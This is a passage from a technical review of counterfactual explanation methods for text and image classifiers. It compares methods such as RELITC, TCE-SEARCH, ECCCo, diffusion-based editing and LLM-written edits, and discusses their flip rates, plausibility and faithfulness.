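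Both programs convince the judge more often when they rewrite more of the review. Treviso and colleagues think that keeping edits strictly minimal makes them less convincing, which fits the two-feature example. But the human edits are both the smallest in the table and the most convincing, presumably because people know which few words express the opinion.

CREST can also use its rationaliser as a filter, discarding edits that it does not classify as the target label. This raised the judge's agreement from 75.8% to 86.4% with 30% of the words masked, and from 93.2% to 97.4% with 50% masked. The gain was larger on inference problems, from 75.5% to 96.4% with 30% masked. So if an edit changes one good classifier's prediction, that is some evidence that the gold label has changed, though two classifiers trained on similar reviews can both rely too heavily on ratings.

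Human raters supported the ranking. Two people rated 50 film reviews and two others rated 50 inference problems for validity and naturalness. They put human edits first, CREST second and MiCE third. But both programs had masked half the words, so the study did not cover the small edits that MiCE normally looks for.

Treviso and colleagues then trained the rationaliser on its own counterfactuals, with an incentive to select the words that the editor had changed. After this training, rewriting the selected words of a film review flipped the prediction 86.4% of the time, up from 81.2%. On inference problems, the rate barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.7%, and accuracy on problems that people had revised fell from 71.1% to 67.0%.

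RELITC scores words with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and so captures more than the model's sensitivity at a single point. Like MiCE, it masks the highest-scoring words and searches for the smallest share that flips the prediction. It trains BERT to fill the gaps, with the classifier's predicted label placed in front of each text. BERT fills one gap at a time, starting where its predictions have the lowest entropy. For example, it fills a gap where one word has a 90% probability before a gap where ten words are equally likely. This order leaves more surrounding text in place for the harder choices.

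Betti and colleagues found that RELITC makes smaller edits than MiCE but fails more often. On Yelp reviews of businesses, RELITC's edits had an average size of 0.124 and MiCE's 0.239, with flip rates of 94.3% and 99.9%. On tweets classified as sexist or not, the sizes were 0.290 and 0.540, and the flip rates 78.4% and 98.3%. The average sizes cover only successful edits, so RELITC's exclude the hard texts it failed on, which makes its edits look smaller. In a text-by-text comparison that counted each failure as a loss, RELITC still did better on edit size in all four datasets, though in one it won only 53% of the time.

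It was also faster, taking 0.5 seconds per tweet on the sexism task, compared with 12 for MiCE. The difference was small on the Yelp reviews, at 8.8 seconds compared with 10.1.

An experiment without task-specific training shows how much the flip rate depends on the length of the search. Without this training, BERT in RELITC flipped only 74% of the Yelp predictions and 61% of those for offensive tweets, while T5 in MiCE flipped 99.5% of those for film reviews. The tasks and language models differ, but RELITC also tries at most 60 versions of a text, while MiCE tries up to 420. With fewer attempts, each edit has to be better chosen, so the flip rate becomes a more useful measure of guidance.

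RELITC does not depend on gradients. In a small test with 100 texts from each dataset, it worked about as well with SHAP as with Integrated Gradients, and on Yelp reviews SHAP reduced the edit size from 0.119 to 0.084. BERT is a more serious limit because it puts one token in each gap, so RELITC can replace words but cannot add a phrase. It could not have inserted the planted sentence that MiCE found.

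Betti and colleagues had people compare edited tweets for fluency and for how well they kept the original content, but not for whether an offensive tweet had become inoffensive. Their data do show that an edit can change the true label without changing a model's prediction. Human edits meant to reverse the gold label produced the target prediction for only 76.6% of short Yelp sentences and 75.2% of sexist tweets.

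**TCE-SEARCH** treats the task as finding a route from the original text to one with the target label. Each step replaces, inserts or removes a word. The replacements come from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on texts of the target class, and from lists of words unusually common in that class. For sentiment, the method also uses antonyms. It uses a language model to discard any version much less probable than the original.

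To decide which version to develop next, the search picks the one with the lowest value of

(1 − w)·d + w·h, where h = max(0, (τ − p)/τ)

Here d is the distance from the original, p is the classifier's probability for the target label, and τ is the probability required. Suppose τ is 0.5, version A has d = 0.1 and p = 0.2, and version B has d = 0.3 and p = 0.4. Then h is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. With w = 1, the score depends only on the classifier, and the search continues from B. With w = 0.25, the score is 0.225 for A and 0.275 for B, so the search continues from A. The program starts with w = 1 to find a counterfactual quickly, then halves w and searches again for a closer one. If it finds nothing, it returns the nearest training text that the classifier assigns to the target class.

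Gilo and Markovitch compared TCE-SEARCH with MiCE on the same RoBERTa-large film-review classifier that Ross and colleagues had used. They report that TCE-SEARCH generally stays closer to the original, but this depends on the measure. It did better on all four datasets in similarity of meaning and grammatical structure. MiCE changed clearly fewer words on Yelp reviews (0.266 against 0.56) and Amazon reviews (0.32 against 0.448), more on short film reviews (0.256 against 0.207), and about the same number on tweets about airlines. Unlike MiCE, TCE-SEARCH directly minimised whichever distance it was judged on.

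It also had more computing time than MiCE, with 2,000 language model calls per text. Gilo and Markovitch estimate that MiCE makes about 1,080 calls, but they count the first round as full-sized. By Ross and colleagues' formula, MiCE needs at most 840.

Their ablation supports the finding from MiCE that knowledge of the target class keeps edits small. Without the word lists, the average edit grew on all eight datasets, for example from 0.269 to 0.464 for film genre recognition. Removing the antonyms made no significant difference. These tests used random forests, classifiers made of many decision trees, which have no gradients for MiCE to follow.

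The human raters in this study judged whether each text was a film review, and gave the originals 3.66 out of 5 and the edits 3.33. They were not asked whether the reviews were positive or negative. The search requires a plausible text for which the model predicts the target class. As with MiCE, whether the gold label also changes depends on the words associated with that class.

The generator can also choose where to edit without a classifier. In *TimpaTeks*, Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026) use a language model that can rewrite any part of a text. They compare each word's probability under a prompt for the original class with its probability under a prompt for the target class, then mask the words whose probability changes and have the model rewrite them. In the glowing war-film review, this would probably replace both the praise and the 7/10, since neither suits a negative review.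 The edit would then not show that changing the score alone was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

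## Keeping a model-guided search on realistic inputs

MiCE uses a language model to write words that suit the target class. With tables and images, a program can change the input's numbers directly, but a search that only follows the gradient of the model being explained tends to produce unrealistic inputs. Researchers have therefore added a term that keeps the search near real examples of the target class.

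### Adding a penalty for implausible edits

The search then minimises the sum of three terms:

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁·d(x, x′) + λ₂·u(x′)

The classification loss ℓ falls as the model's output approaches the target label, d is the distance from the original input, and u is high for edits that don't resemble real members of the target class. One choice for u is −log p(x′ | y′), where p is the density of real inputs with the target label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much distance and implausibility count. The image method in *CounterFlow* (2026) requires a minimum density instead of penalizing low density.

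The two-feature example shows what happens as λ₂ grows. The gold label is the sign of x₁, the model predicts the sign of x₁ + 2x₂, and the original input is (1, 0). Suppose that real negative inputs centre on (−1, 0), and let u be the squared distance from that point. Let d be the squared distance from the original input, and set λ₁ = 1. Let ℓ be zero when the prediction is negative and prohibitively high otherwise.

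Without ℓ, the best edit would be a weighted average of the two points, ((1 − λ₂)/(1 + λ₂), 0). If the model labels that average positive, the search instead returns the nearest point across the model's boundary.

| λ₂ | Edited input | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just past (0.8, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.4 | Positive |
| 1/3 | Just past (0.4, −0.2) | −0.6 | −0.2 | Positive |
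| 1 | Just past (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | At the boundary |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | Negative |
| Very large | Close to (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | Negative |

Raising λ₂ to 1 brings the edit to the gold boundary but also removes the evidence that the model gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. When λ₂ is above 1, the weighted average already lies on the model's negative side, so the model has no further influence on the result. At λ₂ = 3, every classifier that labels (−0.5, 0) negative would get the same explanation.

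*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires both a realistic image and a change perpendicular to the decision boundary. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular falls from 1 to 0.45 as the weight λ₂ rises from 0 to 1, so no weight meets both requirements.

Nobody knows the true density of real data, so researchers estimate it or train a generative model. REVISE, a method from 2019, uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an input into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the input from the list. REVISE follows the explained model's gradient back through the second network and adjusts only the list, so every candidate is something the autoencoder can produce.

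A realistic edit can still exploit a flaw in the model. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) raises this objection to five image methods, which keep the search among realistic images but have no safeguard against prediction flips that depend on a small local irregularity in the classifier.

### Justified counterfactuals

Some irregularities are isolated pockets where a classifier assigns a label although no training example with that label is nearby. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) argues that a counterfactual from such a pocket is an artefact of the classifier. For example, a physician would have little use for an explanation that no medical case supports.

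A counterfactual e is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example a with the same predicted label, without crossing the model's decision boundary. A program can't check every point on a path, so the practical test is whether a chain of points links e to a, with each point less than a small distance ε from the next and all of them receiving the same label.

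To measure how common unjustified counterfactuals are, a program takes an input and finds the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label. It draws many random points from a ball centered on the input, with this example on its edge, and keeps those the model gives the other label. A clustering algorithm then groups the points that short steps connect. If a group contains no training example, the program widens the area until the group connects to one or stops growing.

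Laugel and colleagues also tested three search methods. Growing Spheres looks for the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance, HCLS looks for the one the classifier is most confident about within a distance limit, and LORE looks for one that changes few features. They ran these methods only on inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The classifiers were random forests, except for one support vector classifier.

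| Data | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | HCLS failures | Growing Spheres failures | LORE failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Reoffending | 81% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Picking a nearby counterfactual at random would fail at least 25% of the time on these vulnerable inputs, so the searches did much better than chance on the housing and reoffending data. The iris figures probably come from very few flowers, because the average risk on that dataset was small. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE fail less often because they accept edits further from the original, which are more likely to get past a pocket.

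A justified counterfactual can still be far from real data. A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), therefore adds a measure of proximity. This is the edit's distance from the nearest real example of its class, divided by that example's distance from its own nearest neighbour. For one iris flower, the edit from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98.

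Neither measure establishes that the gold label has changed. In the two-feature example, the model's negative region is half of the plane, so a straight line within it connects the edit just past (0.8, −0.4) to the real negative inputs. The edit therefore counts as justified, although its gold label is positive. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression, which also has a straight boundary, can never fail their test, and that adversarial examples seemed to pass it in early experiments.

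### Realism from a second model

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object that methods such as REVISE can mislead users about the classifier. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits can draw a convincing seven whether or not the classifier has learned what sevens look like, so a user may credit the classifier with realism that comes from the autoencoder.

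In one example, three methods altered the same image of a nine until a simple network, which classifies handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, labelled it a seven with high confidence. The search by Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost identical to the original. A method by Schut and colleagues, which searches for confident predictions, produced something like an adversarial example. Only the image from REVISE looked much like a seven. All three methods flipped the prediction, so the flip rate cannot show which one best reflects the network.

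Time-series explanations have a similar problem. The method in *GRAIL* (2026) can use any of several generators, but according to the paper, a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measurement less meaningful.

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y′), the real distribution of inputs in the target class. They call it faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the explained model has learned for that class. The two distributions match only if the model has learned what inputs in the target class look like.

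An ordinary classifier does not output such a distribution, but the raw scores it gives each class before computing probabilities can define one. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy E(x | y′) as the negative of the target class's score, and treat low-energy inputs as typical of that class under the model. They sample from the learned distribution by starting with a random input and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. An edit's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

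Their method, ECCCo, needs no second network. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁·d(x, x′) + λ₂·E(x′ | y′) + λ₃·Ω(x′)

The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction. This technique rules out labels that fit the input too poorly, using a threshold set on held-out data. Only the label 7 might remain for a clear seven, while both 7 and 9 might remain for an ambiguous digit. Ω grows with the number of remaining labels and is smoothed so that it has a gradient.

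In the two-feature example, suppose the model gives the negative class a score of −(x₁ + 2x₂) and the positive class a score of 0. The energy of the negative class is then x₁ + 2x₂. If we leave out Ω and keep the earlier distance and classification loss, the edited input is (0.5, −1) at λ₂ = 1 and (0, −2) at λ₂ = 2. The edit still changes x₂ twice as much as x₁, so it still reflects the model's weights. But (0, −2) is further than the original input from the real negative inputs around (−1, 0). By ECCCo's standard this is the right result, because the model does not favour inputs near (−1, 0).

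Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. The table gives results for California housing data with two kinds of classifier, and lower numbers are better. Joint energy models are networks trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions of variation in the data.

| Classifier and search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
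|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks: Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks: REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks: ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks: ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Joint energy models: Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models: REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models: ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models: ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

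With ordinary networks, ECCCo's edits were the most faithful and the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues write that ECCCo substantially improves plausibility on this dataset and on a credit dataset, but this is true only for the joint energy models. For ordinary networks on the credit data, ECCCo's implausibility was 2.13, compared with 0.95 for the basic search. On handwritten digits, too, its images were less plausible than those of the basic search.

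The results for joint energy models support the main argument better. For these models, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo, and ECCCo was almost as plausible as REVISE. Using a second model seems to do little harm when it has learned much the same thing about the data as the model being explained. But a reader can't tell whether it has from REVISE's edits alone, because they look about equally realistic for both kinds of classifier (0.58 and 0.59). ECCCo's edits differ in realism between the two, so they can reveal a classifier that has learned little about the target class.

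The faithfulness scores need some caution. ECCCo lowers the energy of its edits, and the test compares them with samples that also have low energy, so the measure favours ECCCo. Energy also depends on more than the model's predictions. Adding the same amount to the scores of all classes, even an amount that varies from input to input, changes the energies but leaves every predicted probability the same. Two models that give the same probabilities for every input could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so training with it doesn't favour one of these sets of energies over another. Joint energy models are trained with a loss that also depends on the energies, so the measure is more convincing for them.

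### Help from a robust classifier

Large photographs are harder to edit than digits, and researchers often use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add noise to a photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise over 100 steps. Starting halfway preserves the photograph's rough layout. At each step, they estimate the finished image and nudge it towards both the target class and the original.

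The nudge has the form

0.1·(class direction) − 0.15·(distance direction)

where both directions have length 1. The distance direction is the one in which the distance from the original grows fastest, so subtracting it keeps the image close. The obvious class direction is the explained classifier's gradient, but for most classifiers this produced tiny changes that resembled adversarial examples, even with the diffusion model's help.

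Augustin and colleagues therefore bring in a robust classifier, one trained to withstand small malicious changes. The gradients of such classifiers tend to point towards recognisable features, such as the stripes of a tiger. If the robust classifier's gradient is within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient, the method uses the robust one. If the angle is larger, the method turns the robust gradient until it is only 30° away:

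class direction = cos 30°·a + sin 30°·b ≈ 0.87a + 0.5b

Here a is the direction of the explained classifier's gradient, and b is the direction of the part of the robust gradient that is perpendicular to a. A small step in the combined direction raises the explained classifier's confidence at 87% of the fastest possible rate, so that classifier still strongly influences the step. But b comes entirely from the robust classifier, and it may account for most of the visible change.

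The comparisons in the original paper don't settle whether the images show the behaviour of the classifier being explained or that of the second, robust classifier used to guide the search. Twenty participants judged that 62.0% of the method's images contained meaningful changes, against 48.4% and 38.7% for two rival methods. But all three methods were explaining a classifier that was already robust, so a second one wasn't needed.

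*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested the projection by running the method with and without it on seven classifiers. The other classifiers judged each edited image as a stand-in for the gold label. The table shows how often the explained classifier and one of the judges, ConvNeXt, assigned the target label. ConvNeXt labels 87.8% of ordinary test images correctly.

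| Explained classifier | Own prediction, with projection | Own prediction, without | ConvNeXt agrees, with projection | ConvNeXt agrees, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robust classifier itself | 84% | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Swin, a large modern network | 90% | 71% | 64% | 28% |
| AlexNet, an older network | 99% | 98% | 38% | 8% |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0% | 0% | 17% | 1% |

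The untrained network has learned nothing about any class, yet ConvNeXt assigned the target label to 17% of the counterfactuals generated for it. Other trained judges did so for 14% to 23%. Without the projection, the figure was at most 4% for every judge. The recognisable features in those images therefore came from the robust classifier.

Väth and colleagues propose discarding any image to which the explained classifier does not give the target label. This would remove all the images for the untrained network, but it would not show where the features in the remaining images came from. Swin gives the target label to most of its images, so the filter would keep them, yet removing the projection cuts ConvNeXt's agreement from 64% to 28%. This suggests that much of what looks meaningful in Swin's explanations depends on the robust classifier.

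This matters most when people use the images to decide whether to trust a classifier. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the same projection to eye scans. Using an ordinary classifier's gradients to make healthy scans look diseased produced hardly noticeable lesions. Adding a robust classifier made the changes more realistic. A doctor who saw the clearer lesions might conclude that the ordinary classifier looks for them, although its own gradients barely produced them.

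In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) also conclude that the robust classifier confounds the explanations, and they replace it with a filter. A diffusion model that can generate images of a named class implicitly contains a classifier, because its output changes when it receives the class name. For each small part of the image, the filter compares the direction of that change with the gradient of the classifier being explained. If the angle between them exceeds a set limit, the filter sets the gradient to zero there.

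The filter removes parts of the explained classifier's gradient without adding a direction of its own. It made the images more realistic, reducing a standard measure of their difference from real photographs from 21.7 to 14.0, but it also lowered the prediction flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. If a classifier recognises a class by something the diffusion model does not associate with that class, such as a photographer's watermark, the filter may remove the evidence a developer needs.

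Farid and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their explanations on real photographs. When a classifier misidentified young bald eagles, the counterfactuals added white heads, which the birds develop only as adults. The researchers then collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. The counterfactuals had also suggested weaknesses on painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals, and the classifier got 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals wrong. These results confirm the weaknesses regardless of what the diffusion model contributed to the edits, but this check cannot find a weakness that the filter has hidden.

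### Training a model to have plausible counterfactuals

If a model has not learned what the target class looks like, a search needs outside knowledge to produce plausible counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* changes the model instead. It defines a model's explanatory capacity as the extent to which faithful counterfactuals that flip the prediction are also plausible and actionable. Actionable edits respect practical limits. For example, they don't require a loan applicant to become younger.

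During training, the program repeatedly picks some inputs, chooses a random target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals to the model as it currently stands. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ_div·[E(x⁺ | y⁺) − E(x′ | y⁺)] + λ_adv·ℓ(f(x_adv), y_adv) + λ_reg·R

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, y⁺ is the target class, x⁺ is a real example of it, and x′ is the finished counterfactual. Reducing this term trains the model to score the real example as more typical of the class and the counterfactual as less typical. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects cancel out.

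The third term trains the model to classify x_adv correctly, where x_adv is an intermediate step of each search at which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. R adds up the squared energies of x⁺ and x′, which keeps those energies from growing too large.

The second term would help the model in the two-feature example. The model's score for the negative class is −x₁ − 2x₂. Suppose x⁺ is (−1, 0) and x′ is (0.8, −0.4). Reducing the term moves the weights in the direction x⁺ − x′ = (−1.8, 0.4). After a step of 0.5, the score is −1.9x₁ − 1.8x₂, so the model no longer gives x₂ more weight than x₁. The nearest counterfactual to (1, 0) moves from (0.8, −0.4) to about (0.47, −0.50). It is still adversarial, but much closer to the gold boundary at x₁ = 0.

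To make the model rely less on a feature people cannot change, such as age, the program gives x⁺ the same age as x′ before comparing them. Age then cannot help the model tell the two apart, so it has to use other features. The paper proves that this lowers the relative weight of age in a linear classifier, under strong assumptions about the data.

The experiments compared counterfactual training with ordinary training of the same network on nine datasets, six of which are in the table. ECCCo generated the counterfactuals without its uncertainty term. The cost column shows how large the edits had to be when some features could not change, and the last column covers searches without that restriction.

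| Data | Fall in implausibility | Fall in cost | Searches that flipped the prediction, ordinary → counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 59% | 43% | 51% → 100% |
| California housing | 11% | 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% → 94% |
| Credit card default | 10% | −18% (a rise) | 100% → 72% |
| Adult census | 0.2%, not significant | 4%, not significant | 99% → 68% |
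| Handwritten digits | 6% | −35% (a rise) | 100% → 100% |

The gains in plausibility on real data are modest when measured by average distance from real examples of the target class. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, fell by 25% to 63% on the four real tabular datasets, but its result for digits was too uncertain to interpret. Both measures cover only successful searches. On the credit card data, more than a quarter of searches failed after counterfactual training, so some of the improvement there may come from leaving out the hardest cases.

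Changing a digit took a larger edit with the new network because the small adversarial edits that worked on the ordinary network no longer did. The new models were also much more resistant to attacks, and their accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. On that dataset, the model also became more sensitive to age, although it was supposed to rely on age less.

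Using REVISE for the search during training usually brought smaller improvements than using ECCCo, and it sometimes made the counterfactuals less plausible. This fits the objection to second models, because when an autoencoder makes the edits realistic, training on them does little to correct the classifier.

Counterfactual training cannot explain a model that is already in use. Applying it only in the second half of training still brought improvements, but it produces a different model with different decision boundaries. If a bank's old model refused someone a loan, a plausible counterfactual from the retrained model would not explain that refusal. The explanation has to come from the old model, even if its nearest counterfactual describes an applicant unlike anyone who has ever repaid a loan.

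## Using a language model to write the edits

A large language model can make edits to text realistic, as a diffusion model or a robust classifier does for images. It writes fluent sentences and has learned what makes a review negative or a news story about sport, so unlike MiCE's editor, it needs no further training on the task. But it has no information about where a particular classifier's decision boundary lies.

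### A prompt and nothing else

FIZLE, the method in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, uses only prompting. The naive version gives a language model a text and the label a classifier assigned to it, and asks for minimal edits that would change the label. In the guided version, the language model first lists the words that caused the classifier to assign that label, then changes as few of them as possible.

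The language model has to guess which words to list, because it never receives the classifier's scores or gradients. When Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran the guided version on news articles with Llama3-8B in *FitCF*, 64.5% of the lists included words that did not appear in the article.

The label in the prompt contains no information specific to the classifier either. The experiments tested FIZLE on a DistilBERT classifier and scored only the inputs it had labelled correctly, so each predicted label was also the gold label. Any other classifier that labelled the same text correctly would have led to the same prompt and, apart from random variation, the same edit. FIZLE's generation is therefore model-independent, although its edits are used to explain one classifier.

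The table shows how often the edits flipped DistilBERT's predictions. The numbers in brackets measure how similar each edit is in meaning to the original, where 1 means identical.

| Language model and prompt | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, naive | 99.6% (0.87) | 84.4% (0.65) | 78.0% (0.88) |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% (0.89) | 82.4% (0.65) | 73.6% (0.88) |
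| GPT-4o, naive | 99.6% (0.72) | 90.1% (0.41) | 79.4% (0.90) |
| GPT-4o, guided | 93.6% (0.85) | 62.5% (0.74) | 66.6% (0.92) |
| Llama 3 8B, naive | 97.3% (0.71) | 75.4% (0.71) | 61.6% (0.71) |
| Llama 3 8B, guided | 91.0% (0.80) | 47.5% (0.73) | 44.9% (0.81) |

Film reviews are easy because the classifier and the language model have learned much the same thing about sentiment. On news, GPT-4o flipped 90% of the predictions, but it rewrote the articles so heavily that their similarity to the originals fell to 0.41. Restricting its edits to the words it had listed kept the articles recognisable but lowered the flip rate by 28 percentage points. Without information about the classifier's decision boundary, a language model has to rewrite heavily to be almost certain of crossing it, because small changes often fail to.

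### Adding information from the classifier

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests two ways of using the classifier to guide the edits. The first uses the classifier's gradients to find the most important 25% of the words, then lists those words in the prompt and instructs the language model to change them.

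The second method uses the classifier afterwards. The language model writes n candidates without seeing a word list, the classifier labels each one, and the program returns

x′ = the candidate x̂ᵢ with the smallest d(x̂ᵢ, x), among those with f(x̂ᵢ) = y′

If no candidate receives the target label, the method returns the one closest to the original. Nguyen and colleagues used five candidates for film reviews and ten for sentence inference.

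The table gives their results for using Llama-3.1-8B to explain BERT classifiers that were about 90% accurate. Edit size is the average number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Information from the classifier | Reviews flipped | Edit size | Inference flipped | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
| Important words | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Checks on candidates | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
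| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |
| MiCE, for comparison | 100% | 38.5 | 85% | 5.6 |

Checking the candidates with the classifier nearly doubled the flip rate on the inference task and made the edits smaller. The word list lowered the flip rate on that task, whether or not the classifier checked the results. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2 showed the same pattern there.

The language models followed the list. On inference problems, they changed 70% to 75% of the important words, up from between 0% and 40%. But they often deleted the words or swapped them for synonyms. In a complaint about a film's casting, GPT-4o-mini changed "look" to "glance" and "matches" to "fits", and the review stayed negative. The lists can also be long and unhelpful. One prompt listed 50 words to change in a review, including "axe", "plants" and "time". Feature attribution finds words that support the old label, but not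 replacements that would support the new one.

Checking candidates also has a limit, because it only helps if at least one of them flips the prediction. If each candidate had an independent 45% chance of flipping it, ten candidates would include a flip 99.7% of the time. The actual figure was 84%, so all ten failed for about one input in six. Filtering Polyjuice's proposals has the same limit.

### A classifier with its labels reversed

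An accurate classifier mostly agrees with the language model about what the labels mean. A high flip rate could therefore mean that the edits reflect the classifier's behaviour, or only that both models have learned the same task. To distinguish these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it learned to label praise as negative and complaints as positive. It labelled only 17% of ordinary reviews correctly.

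Suppose this classifier labels a glowing review negative. The target label is positive, and replacing the praise with complaints would produce it. A language model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "positive" will add praise, which makes the classifier more confident in "negative".

The prompts asked the language models to adapt to the reversed labels, but the flip rates still fell sharply.

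| Language model and guidance | Accurate classifier | Reversed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, important words | 94% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1, checks | 99% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1, both | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, important words | 97% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checks | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini, both | 99% | 54% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language models rely on their own knowledge rather than on the classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the accurate classifier was BERT and the reversed one was logistic regression, which may be harder or easier to flip for other reasons. Still, the size of the drop fits their explanation. Checks work better than the word list because the language model doesn't need to understand the classifier, and only one candidate in five has to flip the prediction, even by accident.

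A reversed classifier is an extreme case, but an ordinary classifier behaves like one wherever it has learned something people would not expect. Developers most need an explanation in those cases, which are also where the language model's own knowledge is least useful.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The *FitCF* paper describes two methods that also put important words in the prompt. ZeroCF takes FIZLE's guided prompt and replaces the guessed words with words that a feature attribution method found important to a BERT classifier. FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt, along with the important words of the text to be edited. To make the examples, it groups the texts in a dataset by similarity, picks some near the centre of each group, edits them with ZeroCF and keeps the edits that flip BERT's prediction.

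BERT checks the examples but does not check or score the final edits. Wang and colleagues scored them by asking the language model that had written each edit to label it, then counting how often that label differed from the original one. With Qwen2.5-72B, the rate on news articles was 21.5% for FIZLE and between 39% and 77% for FitCF, depending on the attribution method. For ZeroCF, which has the important words but no examples, the rate was 17% to 25%.

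The examples evidently help this language model write edits that it then labels differently. It is unclear whether they help explain BERT, because these rates don't measure how often BERT's prediction changed, and a different judge model might have scored the edits differently. Wang and colleagues also report that more faithful attribution methods led to better counterfactuals. With this measure, the correlation could arise simply because BERT and the language model rely on similar words.

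### iFlip's loop

iFlip, the 2026 method by Wang and colleagues whose edits also served as training data, lets a language model correct its failed attempts. The loop runs as follows:

1. The explained classifier labels the original text, and the program sets a different target label.
2. The language model writes a first draft. The prompt asks for minimal changes that flip the label and includes a hint about the task.
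3. The classifier labels the draft. If it assigns the target label, the program returns the draft and stops.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives the original, the failed draft and some feedback, and rewrites the draft. The program then returns to step 3, for up to five rewrites.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, a list of important words, or the language model's own plain-language critique of its draft. A combined version uses all three. The printed prompts for confidence and important words describe the draft as already having the desired label, so they do not show what the language model received after a failure.

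One example starts from a business story about the mining company Gold Fields, which won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover. The target label was World. An early draft mentioned international concerns and the United Nations but kept the appeal and the rival company, and BERT still predicted Business. The next version dropped the rival and described a worldwide debate about the effect of mining on international stability, and BERT predicted World.

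The new version reads like world news, so the gold label has plausibly changed as well. But so much of the text is different that a reader can't tell which change altered BERT's prediction.

The table compares iFlip with simpler methods when LLaMA3.3-70B wrote the edits and BERT was the classifier being explained. Similarity is again in brackets. A flip counts even if the new label is not the target.

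| Method | News topics | Film reviews | Inference, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive prompt | 41.6% (0.707) | 92.4% (0.868) | 53.4% (0.929) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, important words | 52.6% (0.694) | 88.7% (0.869) | 27.1% (0.937) |
| iFlip, confidence | 89.0% (0.468) | 99.6% (0.877) | 64.2% (0.843) |
| iFlip, natural-language feedback | 90.0% (0.527) | 99.6% (0.895) | 68.0% (0.861) |
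| iFlip, combined feedback | 97.5% (0.460) | 100% (0.896) | 60.2% (0.931) |

On news, natural-language feedback raises FIZLE's flip rate from 41.6% to 90.0%, while similarity falls from 0.707 to 0.527. Wang and colleagues describe the balance as favourable because, across all their experiments, the flip rate rose by 78.8% on average and similarity fell by only 4.95%. On news with this language model, however, similarity fell by a quarter, much more than the average.

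On film reviews, iFlip beat FIZLE on both measures because its first prompt was better; its rewriting loop contributed almost nothing. LLaMA3.3-70B needed an average of 0.01 rewrites per review, so about 99% of its first drafts must have succeeded.

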